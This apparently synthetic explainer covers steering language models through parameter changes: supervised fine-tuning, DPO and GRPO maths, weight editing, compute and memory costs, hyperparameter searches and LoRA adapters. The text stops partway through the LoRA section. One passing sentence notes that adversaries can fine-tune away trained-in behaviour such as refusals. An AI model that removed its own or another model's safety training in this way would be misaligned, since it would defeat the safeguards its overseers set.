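# Controlling language models by changing their parameters: methods, computing cost, scale and transfer

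## What does it mean to control a language model by changing its parameters?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, using billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn input into output. Parameter tuning means controlling the model's behaviour by changing those numbers. Developers do this by training the model further on chosen examples, preferences or rewards (fine-tuning), or by calculating a change to selected weights without an ordinary training run (weight editing). Fine-tuning turned raw text predictors into chat assistants, and most commercial models have gone through it. Some researchers prefer methods that leave the weights alone, because they think changing weights takes too much computation, scales badly and does not carry over to the next model or task.

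### Tokens, weights and two stages of training

A model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which often has more than 50,000. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write with the chain rule:

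P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Every factor depends on the weights, usually written θ. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The weights are set during pretraining. The developer runs the network over a very large collection of text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

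Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a question as text rather than answering it, even when it has learned the answer. An explainer from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a pretrained GPT-3 that may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such questions often appear in exam papers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, describes the same question being followed by more quiz questions about Germany and Italy.

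Post-training, which means all the training after pretraining, supplies the habit. It uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the amounts for two open models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, while post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family used 45 billion. SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it. In both cases, post-training accounts for under one per cent of the text.

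Token counts alone are a poor guide to the effort that training takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining stages of its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

Post-training is a small last portion of training, but it can improve how people rate a model's answers more than a large increase in size does. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT study, in which human judges preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

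### Four ways to intervene

Someone may want a trained model to behave differently, for example to refuse dangerous requests or answer in two sentences. They can change the model's input, the signals inside it as it runs, or its weights.

Prompting changes a model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write it as y = M(x, p), where the model M receives the user's question x and an added text p, and returns y. The added text may be an instruction or a set of worked examples. Türkoğlu notes that GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when researchers put examples before the question.

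Activation steering changes a model's hidden states, also called activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The simplest method takes the hidden state h₊ from an example of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the hidden state h₋ from an example of the unwanted one, giving a steering vector v = h₊ − h₋. While the model answers a new question, the operator replaces the hidden state h at some layer with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ steers towards the unwanted behaviour.

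Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through many small training steps. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while adapter methods such as LoRA keep the original weights fixed and train only a small set of added weights.

Weight editing has a narrower aim. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard task as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*. The edit should make the model complete "Beyoncé's latest album is" with the new title and leave unrelated answers unchanged. Hase and colleagues count a short fine-tuning run as one way to make an edit, while other writers use the word only for changes calculated directly from a formula. Edits don't have to concern facts. *Steer2Edit* (2026) cites edits to particular components of a model that improve its reasoning or safety, and presents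 a method for turning steering vectors into such edits.

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | While the added text stays in the input |
| Activation steering | Hidden states during a run | While the operator keeps adding the vector |
| Fine-tuning | Many or all weights, or an added adapter | Until someone retrains the model, restores the old weights or detaches the adapter |
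| Weight editing | Selected weights | Until someone changes those weights again or restores the old ones |

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) treat the question of reversibility as almost trivial, because fine-tuning is hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights unchanged are easy to undo.

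Anyone who kept a copy of the base model can go back to it by loading the old file. It is harder to remove one change and keep the others, because they all sit in the same weights. Further fine-tuning can also undo a trained-in behaviour against the owner's wishes. CSET points to research in which adversaries did this deliberately, and adds that developers sometimes do it by accident. Prompts can also be long-lasting, since a company can place one in front of every conversation for as long as it likes.

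Steering and tuning are more similar than they appear in the table. Much of a network consists of layers that compute Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W a matrix of weights and b a list of constants called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes fine-tuning a layer as changing both W and b, LoRA as changing W by means of two thin matrices, and steering as changing only b. Adding the same vector λv to a layer's output for every token gives exactly the same result as replacing b with b + λv, so an operator could write the vector into the weights file once instead of adding it at each run. But a changed bias shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input, whereas a change ΔW to the weights adds ΔW·x, which is large for some inputs and close to zero for others.

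### Learning from example answers

Fine-tuning needs a number that falls as the behaviour improves, because training works by moving the weights downhill on that number. This number is the loss. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, give the standard choice, the cross-entropy per token. For one prompt x with an example answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T it is

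L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

The model does not write anything during this computation. The trainer feeds in the prompt and the example answer, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer, takes the natural logarithm of each, and averages with the sign reversed. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. The trainer then works out the gradient ∇L, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and takes a small step the other way:

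θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is tiny, typically well under a thousandth.

Suppose the example answer is the single token "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. After some training steps, the probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls by 1.39 to −log 0.8 = 0.22. If the answer were instead two tokens with initial probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, its probability would still be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and its total loss would be 1.61, or 0.80 per token.

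The push also weakens as the model improves. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the right token has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The size of the slope is 0.8 when p is 0.2, and 0.2 when p is 0.8.

These figures are close to those of a real run that Verma reports, in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the right token rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74.

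Because the loss in imitation training contains only text to copy, it can't directly mark an answer as bad, and the model can at best match whoever wrote the examples. Verma describes a model trained on thousands of traces of people using a search engine, many of whom searched again when the first results were inadequate. The tuned model wrote queries that looked just like theirs, but when given a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

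### Learning from pairs of answers

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference optimisation uses such judgements to train a language model. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that doesn't need a reward model. Its loss looks arbitrary without the derivation.

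They start from the aim that the older method already had. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model being tuned gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference. The aim is a high average reward r(x, y), minus a penalty of β times the distance between the two models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The penalty keeps the tuned model from wandering off into text where the reward means nothing. This problem has an exact solution:

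π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. It is hopeless to compute, since it runs over all possible answers. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Now a theory of preference comes in. The Bradley–Terry model holds that a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of the rewards matters, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so the term with Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss made entirely of probabilities that the two models can supply:

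L_DPO = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

At the start of training, the tuned model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. For example, with β = 1, the reference might give the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. If training brings the tuned model's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2, the preferred answer's probability has doubled, which adds log 2 = 0.69 to the margin, and the rejected answer's has halved, which adds another 0.69. The margin is then 1.39, σ(1.39) is 0.8, and the loss has fallen to −log 0.8 = 0.22.

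A small β lets the model move far from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the same shift in odds would reduce the loss only to 0.63. To reach 0.22, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of about a million instead of four. Modest changes at each token can produce a shift that large, since 15 per cent at each of a hundred tokens multiplies to about a million.

DPO's loss depends on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so the loss can improve even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the rejected answer's falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the margin is again 1.39 and the loss again 0.22.

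Rafailov and colleagues also show that each gradient step raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step has a large weight when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. In the example above, the weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. When they left the weight out, the model could degenerate. They tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as the older pipeline.

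### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a program that checks a sum or runs a test on code. The model is called a policy, each token it picks is an action, and the prompt with the tokens written so far is the state.

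A score means little without a standard of comparison: 0.7 may be a triumph on a hard question and a failure on an easy one. The older algorithm, PPO, trains another network about as large as the model itself to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces that network with an average. For each question q it samples a group of G answers o₁ to o_G, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives each answer an advantage. In its simplest form this is the reward minus the group's mean:

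Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

The policy gradient, the direction in which the weights then move, is

∇J = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

If the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.25, gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The update then pushes up the probability of the right answer's tokens three times as hard as it pushes down the probability of each wrong answer's tokens.

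A toy model that can give only two answers, one right and one wrong, illustrates a full step. It starts with a probability of 0.25 for the right answer. With the four advantages, the formula gives a slope of about +0.19 for the raw score of the right answer and −0.19 for that of the wrong one. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to about 0.33.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard tasks. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will produce four identical scores about 96% of the time, and even a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, will contain no successes about half the time. In one of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand usually prevents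 this, because some attempts then succeed and the scores within a group differ.

GRPO as first published has four more parts. It divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns the four numbers above into 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. It averages over the tokens in each answer. It penalises distance from a reference model, much as the objective behind DPO does. It also uses clipping, which means that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the objective.

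*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that two of these additions, dividing by length and dividing by the standard deviation, bias the result. Dividing by length means that each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which may partly explain why answers grow longer during such training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. With one success in 64 attempts the multiplier is about 8, and with 32 successes it is 2. The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and uses plain centred rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it also removes the distance penalty.

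*DeepSeekMath* describes all three kinds of training with one formula, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of some text by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. In DPO, it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one, and in GRPO it depends on the advantage.

The methods also differ in whether they train on a fixed file of examples, a fixed file of pairs, or the model's own latest output. Using the latest output seems to help. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers written by the starting model with training it on correct answers written by the current version of the model. The results were similar at first, but training on the current model's answers later did clearly better. The drawback is that the model must write out every attempt before it can be scored.

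In a small-scale test by Verma, this training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. This suggests that the training mostly made the model choose more reliably among things it could already do. That may be enough for someone who wants to control behaviour rather than create new skills.

### The charge against tuning

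Wang and colleagues, whose own method is a form of steering, write in their review of earlier work that parameter tuning is widely used, but that the sheer number of parameters makes fine-tuning difficult, with "high computational cost, scalability issues, and limited transferability across models and tasks". They mention only fine-tuning in this criticism, but the works they cite just before it as examples of tuning also include studies of weight editing.

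Wang and colleagues give no measurements to support this criticism. Their main experiments compare steering with prompting, and they cite Hase and colleagues for it. That paper is mainly about the philosophical problem of what else a model should believe after an editor gives it a new fact. Hase and colleagues do say in the introduction that interventions in pretraining or fine-tuning appear insufficient for keeping a model's knowledge up to date efficiently. Of their twelve open problems, the most relevant to computing requirements is how much computation a model should use to keep its beliefs consistent. In their experiments, edits spread poorly to related beliefs. This is somewhat relevant to transfer, but only within one model, not between models.

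The criticism could still be true even though its citation is weak, and others have made similar ones. Ostermann and colleagues write that as models grew, even the economical forms of fine-tuning became costly, and separate versions for different tasks became hard to maintain.

Computing resources are the most obvious requirement for changing a model's parameters. They include the arithmetic and memory used in training, both for the successful run and for the failed runs before it.

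"Scalability" is vaguer and covers at least three quantities. The first is the size of the model, since a procedure that is practical at 7 billion parameters may be impractical at 671 billion. The second is the number of changes to a single model. A publisher may want to correct a thousand outdated facts, and each correction may disturb the earlier ones. The third is the number of versions of the model. A company that promises each of ten thousand customers a model tuned to their own documents has to store and run them all. A method that scales in one of these ways may not scale in the others. For example, a single edit may take little compute even on a huge model, but a thousand such edits may damage it.

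The sentence covers at least two kinds of transferability, across tasks and across models. Transfer across tasks concerns how training a model on medical answers affects its legal answers or its refusals. Transfer across models is difficult because a weight change is a list of numbers, one for each weight it alters. The next release of the same model may have weights in the same positions but with different values, and a model with another architecture has no matching positions. The training examples are ordinary text, so a developer can use them on any model by repeating the training. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether a behaviour counts as transferable if moving it to another model requires repeating the full training on the same data.

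## How much computation, memory and trial and error does tuning take?

The computing cost of tuning ranges from under a dollar, for a short supervised run on a small model, to more than a tenth of the pretraining cost, for a leading reasoning model. This cost is simple enough to calculate by hand. The bigger obstacles are often the memory a run needs and the number of runs it takes to get a good one.

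### The arithmetic of one run

Engineers count computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Nearly all of a language model's FLOPs go into matrix multiplication. When a token passes through a layer that computes Wx, the layer multiplies each weight in W by one number in x and adds the product to a running sum. That is two FLOPs per weight, so a forward pass through N weights takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

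Training adds a backward pass, which works out the gradient layer by layer from the last to the first. At each layer it starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and computes two products. Wᵀg is the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the calculation needs for the layer below. The product g·xᵀ gives the gradient for every weight in W. Each product costs about 2 FLOPs per weight, so the backward pass costs 4N and training on D tokens costs

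C ≈ 6 · N · D

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. An accelerator (a chip built for matrix multiplication, like Nvidia's H100) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second finishes in 20 minutes. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 million times as much computation, or 500,000 accelerator-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) assumes a rental price of two dollars per accelerator-hour. At that price, fine-tuning costs about 70 cents and pretraining costs a million dollars.

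That speed is realistic for a large, well-run job. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights, so each token uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights. With N = 37 billion and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The computation took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead used formulas to predict the chip-hours, and got about 2.5 million against a reported total of 2.8 million.

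The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a typical 8-billion-weight model, it adds about 7% to the computation for a token with 2,000 others before it, and doubles the computation for a token with 30,000 before it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies the inefficiency of ordinary attention on long texts as an obstacle to post-training. Its model compares each token in full with only 2,048 selected earlier ones.

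### Memory often runs out first

Running an 8-billion-weight model in the usual 16-bit format takes 2 bytes per weight, or 16 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning takes about nine times as much, mainly because of how the weights are updated. The plain rule, θ − η·∇L, needs only the weights and their gradients. Most fine-tuning uses a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is now the latest gradient for one weight, then typically

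m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

and the weight moves by about η·m/√v. Dividing by √v gives weights with large gradients and weights with small ones steps of similar size. It also means that two more numbers per weight must stay in memory from one step to the next.

Training software usually keeps a second copy of each weight in 32 bits and applies the training steps to that copy, because rounding in 16 bits can erase small steps. In the 16-bit format that most training uses, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Fine-tuning steps are often even smaller relative to the weight. For example, a weight of 0.02 would never change if each step were 0.00001, no matter how many steps it took.

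| Held for each weight | Bytes | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weight in 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| Its gradient in 32 bits | 4 | 32 GB |
| The 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 18 | 144 GB |

At 18 bytes per weight, tuning a 7-billion-weight model takes 126 gigabytes of memory. The common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 20-minute run above does not fit on one H100, even though the chip is fast enough.

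A slower chip can do the same computation by taking longer, but all of these numbers have to be held in memory at every step. The mismatch between computation and memory is greatest in mixture-of-experts models, where the arithmetic depends on the weights in use and the memory on all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take one accelerator about two hours of arithmetic, but storing the numbers at 18 bytes per weight would take 360 chips with 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek pretrained most of the model's weights with Muon, an update rule that keeps one running average instead of two. That reduces the memory needed to 14 bytes per weight, or 280 chips.

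These figures don't include activations. The backward pass computes g·xᵀ from the input x that each layer received for each token, so the software has to store those inputs during the forward pass. In an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, storing only the input to each layer takes about 2 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. Storing every intermediate result takes more than ten times that. Many trainers store only the layer inputs and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which requires a second forward pass and raises the computation from 6N to 8N operations per token.

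The hardware choices in a large tuning study fit this account fairly well. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on H100s with models of five sizes. For models of up to 1.7 billion weights, each chip held a complete copy of everything. At 4 billion weights, where a copy takes 72 gigabytes at 18 bytes per weight, plus 8 for DPO's frozen reference model, they split the numbers over eight chips. When they repeated the 4-billion runs on data cut off at 2,048 tokens instead of 4,096, each chip could hold a complete copy again. They don't give a reason, but shorter texts need less memory for activations.

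Laboratories routinely split a model over many chips, but needing to do so is a barrier for someone with only one chip. Adapters remove most of this barrier because frozen weights need no memory for gradients or the optimizer's running averages.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

Reinforcement learning also requires computation to generate the answers, several for each problem. Generating a token takes 2N FLOPs and training on it takes 6N, so each token takes about 8N in total.

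With 10,000 problems, 32 answers per problem and 1,000 tokens per answer, the total is 320 million tokens. For the 8-billion-weight model, this requires 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 43 times as much computation as the supervised example, and would take 14 hours at the same speed.

Generating the answers is slower than the arithmetic speed assumed above would allow, because a chip has to read every weight from its memory to write each token. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading 16 gigabytes of weights takes 5 milliseconds, and a single answer grows by about 200 tokens a second. Writing the 320 million tokens one answer at a time would take 18 days and use under 1% of the assumed arithmetic speed. Software avoids this by writing hundreds of answers at once, so that each reading of the weights serves them all. But answers differ in length, and chips can sit idle while the last few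 finish.

A thousand-token answer is also short by current standards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that its model used about 16,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition and 42,000 on competitive programming. With 16,000-token answers, the computation rises from 43 to about 680 times that of the supervised run, not counting the extra computation for attention over longer answers.

The 8N figure also omits several other things. Penalising distance from a reference model takes another forward pass, which raises the figure to 10N. A reward model or a language model acting as judge has to read every answer. PPO's extra network doubles the 144 gigabytes if it is as large as the model and trained in the same way. Every problem whose answers all get the same score wastes 32,000 tokens.

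Tasks that involve tools need an environment where the tools can run. DeepSeek's team assembled about 85,000 such tasks for V3.2, including 50,275 for web search and 24,667 for repairing software. For the software tasks, they collected millions of reported problems and proposed fixes from GitHub. An AI agent then installed the packages and ran the tests to build a working environment for each task it kept. The team also had an agent invent general tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, and kept the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filtering alone could take 100 attempts per candidate, about three times the 32 in the worked example.

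Reinforcement learning also goes wrong in ways that supervised training doesn't. It usually uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and small numerical differences between the two can cause problems. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two programs can send the same token through different blocks of weights, so training adjusts weights that weren't used to generate the answer. DeepSeek's team found it crucial to record which blocks each token passed through during generation and force it through the same blocks during training.

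### What developers have spent

DeepSeek's reports give a rare series of figures from one developer. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training thus took 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining and cost $10,000 at the assumed rental price. These figures cover only the official run, not earlier research and test runs. The model also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 series, so its training relied partly on computation already spent on other models.

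DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, cost more. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports a cost of $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, an increase of roughly 5%. According to CTV News, the company trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips after preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, which would cost only $82,000 at two dollars each. If the $294,000 figure uses a similar price, most of the money went on something other than that run.

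By December 2025 the share had risen again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a compute budget for reinforcement learning of more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. V3.2 has as many weights as V3. If the pretraining run in that comparison was like V3's, a tenth of it is about 266,000 chip-hours, more than 50 times what all of V3's post-training took a year earlier.

Some of this growth comes from training many models to release one. For V3.2, the team used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps the specialists but replaces the final model's reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and learns to match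 the probabilities the specialists assign to them. The larger V4 model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. If its post-training also took a tenth as much computation as its pretraining, tuning it took more computation than pretraining the 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens.

The Olmo 3 team's calendar suggests an even higher share, but the number of days a stage takes depends on how many chips it uses. Ettinger and colleagues say pretraining took most of the chip-hours.

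These sums are weaker evidence against tuning than they seem. DeepSeek's team raised the budget because scores kept rising with it, and they attribute open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little post-training. The spending was meant to improve mathematics, programming and tool use. Steering vectors and prompts are not known to produce that kind of improvement on any budget, so they are not a cheaper substitute. Someone who wants shorter answers or firmer refusals needs a budget closer to that of the 20-minute run, or at most V3's $10,000.

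### Data, evaluation and failed runs

For small jobs, the examples can cost far more than the training. The 10 million tokens of the supervised run might be 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each. If a person spent ten minutes writing each one, the examples would take about 3,300 hours, while the training run costs 70 cents. Whether tuning is worth the expense depends on how much the tuned model is used and how well a prompt would have worked instead.

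Srivastava and Aggarwal write that developers turned to feedback from other AI systems because of the limits of human annotation. DeepSeek went further with V4 by having the model being trained also grade the answers, using written marking criteria, on tasks that a program can't check. The team reports that this needed only a small set of human annotations. The method replaces human work with computation, since the model has to write judgements as well as answers.

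Ettinger and colleagues found that testing intermediate versions of the model took a larger share of computation in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers to the test questions. They also had to run each stage repeatedly, because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict good settings for a new base model.

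### Finding the settings

Tuning a model requires choosing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and a few other values before the run starts. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, tried 624 combinations of these values while fine-tuning three small models on puzzles with coloured grids. The learning rate and the length of training mattered most. One model did best at the highest learning rate they gave it, 0.0002, and another at the lowest, 0.00001. The researchers searched again when they changed the form of the answer from a grid to a short program, because the best settings did not carry over reliably.

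Mahadik and colleagues measured how much a bad choice of learning rate or of the constant β worsens the results of DPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on about 259,000 preference pairs and scored them on eleven benchmarks, four of which use a language model to judge chat answers.

For a model with 4 billion weights, the best and worst DPO settings gave results about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and a gap that size means the better model wins about 84.5% of comparisons. The gain from DPO itself was 176 points. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

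Choosing settings by their loss on preference pairs kept out of training takes little computation, but it worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best setting tried and 1 the worst, the settings with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. This may be partly because β appears in the loss, which makes losses at different β hard to compare. But the loss was also unreliable when the team compared learning rates at a fixed β.

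A developer who can't rely on the loss has to test each candidate properly, and the hours add up:

| Qwen3 size | Settings tried | Training, H100-hours | Average per run | Evaluation, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 234 | 23 | 410 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 315 | 32 | 356 |
| 4 billion | 18 | 1,787 | 99 | 723 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 1,578 | 105 | 500 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 2,809 | 165 | 614 |

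At 4 billion weights, a single run took about 99 hours and the whole search took 2,510, about 25 times as much. Including further experiments on Llama models and a second dataset, the study used 11,849 H100-hours, or about $24,000 at two dollars an hour. Evaluation made up 29% of that total and included tests of intermediate versions and a second judge, which an ordinary developer could skip. The total excludes crashed jobs and the supervised fine-tuning that came before DPO.

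The table also shows that a real job can take much longer than its FLOP count implies. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, the arithmetic for one run of a 4-billion-parameter model would take 47 hours, including the reference model's forward pass, even if every answer had filled the 4,096-token limit. The runs took twice that, although most answers were presumably much shorter than the limit.

In the study, copying settings from a small model to a large one sometimes failed completely, so searching on a small model is not a reliable way to save most of this work. Among the nine that the team tried at every size, the best settings at 1.7 billion weights were the worst at 4 billion. On the chat benchmarks, the settings ranked similarly on the two smallest models and similarly on the three largest, but the rankings for the two groups tended to be opposite. When results were averaged over all the benchmarks,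 the rankings were no longer similar even between the 8- and 14-billion models.

Changing the dataset could also make good settings perform badly. The team took the best settings for their main dataset and used them on another, UltraFeedback. They were still the best of the nine for the model with 0.6 billion weights, but the worst for the models with 8 and 14 billion.

These results are somewhat uncertain. The team trained only once with each setting, so luck may explain some of the differences. Several of the best settings were at the edge of the range the team tried, and the scaling results come from one family of models.

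The same shortcut works well in pretraining. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings of a model with 50 million weights, then rescaled them by rule, without tuning again, for a run with about 600 times the computation. For instance, when the layers are *k* times wider and the batch is *m* times larger, the rules divide the learning rate of most weights by *k* and multiply it by the square root of *m*. Without such corrections, learning rates did not transfer between batch sizes either.

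Mahadik and colleagues copied the DPO settings unchanged, so their failures leave open whether such a rule could exist for DPO. The best learning rate tended to fall as their models grew, although it rose between the two smallest. A rule for DPO would also have to account for the preference data and the fine-tuned reference model, neither of which has a counterpart in pretraining.

For now, a short trial on the target model is a better way to choose settings than a full search on a smaller model. After 600 of about 2,000 steps, the ranking of the settings over all benchmarks had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 at 4 billion weights and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the best setting after 600 steps was also the best at the end. Stopping the other 17 runs at that point would have cut the training from 1,787 H100-hours to about 600.

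## Can training a small adapter match training the whole model?

For most fine-tuning jobs, training a small adapter gives almost the same result as training every weight. The most common adapter method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. LoRA can reduce the memory needed to train a model with 8 billion weights by almost 90%. It reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, and in some set-ups it saves no time.

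### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many numbers as W. LoRA builds the change from two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The developer chooses the rank r and the constant α, which sets the strength of the change and is often 32. At rank 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the 16.8 million in W.

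The small size limits what the adapter can do. For an input x, the product Ax is a list of r numbers, and the adapter adds the r columns of B to the layer's output, each multiplied by one of those numbers. A rank-1 adapter therefore adds a single vector, much like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A rank-16 adapter adds a mixture of 16 vectors, whereas full fine-tuning can change the output in all 4,096 directions.

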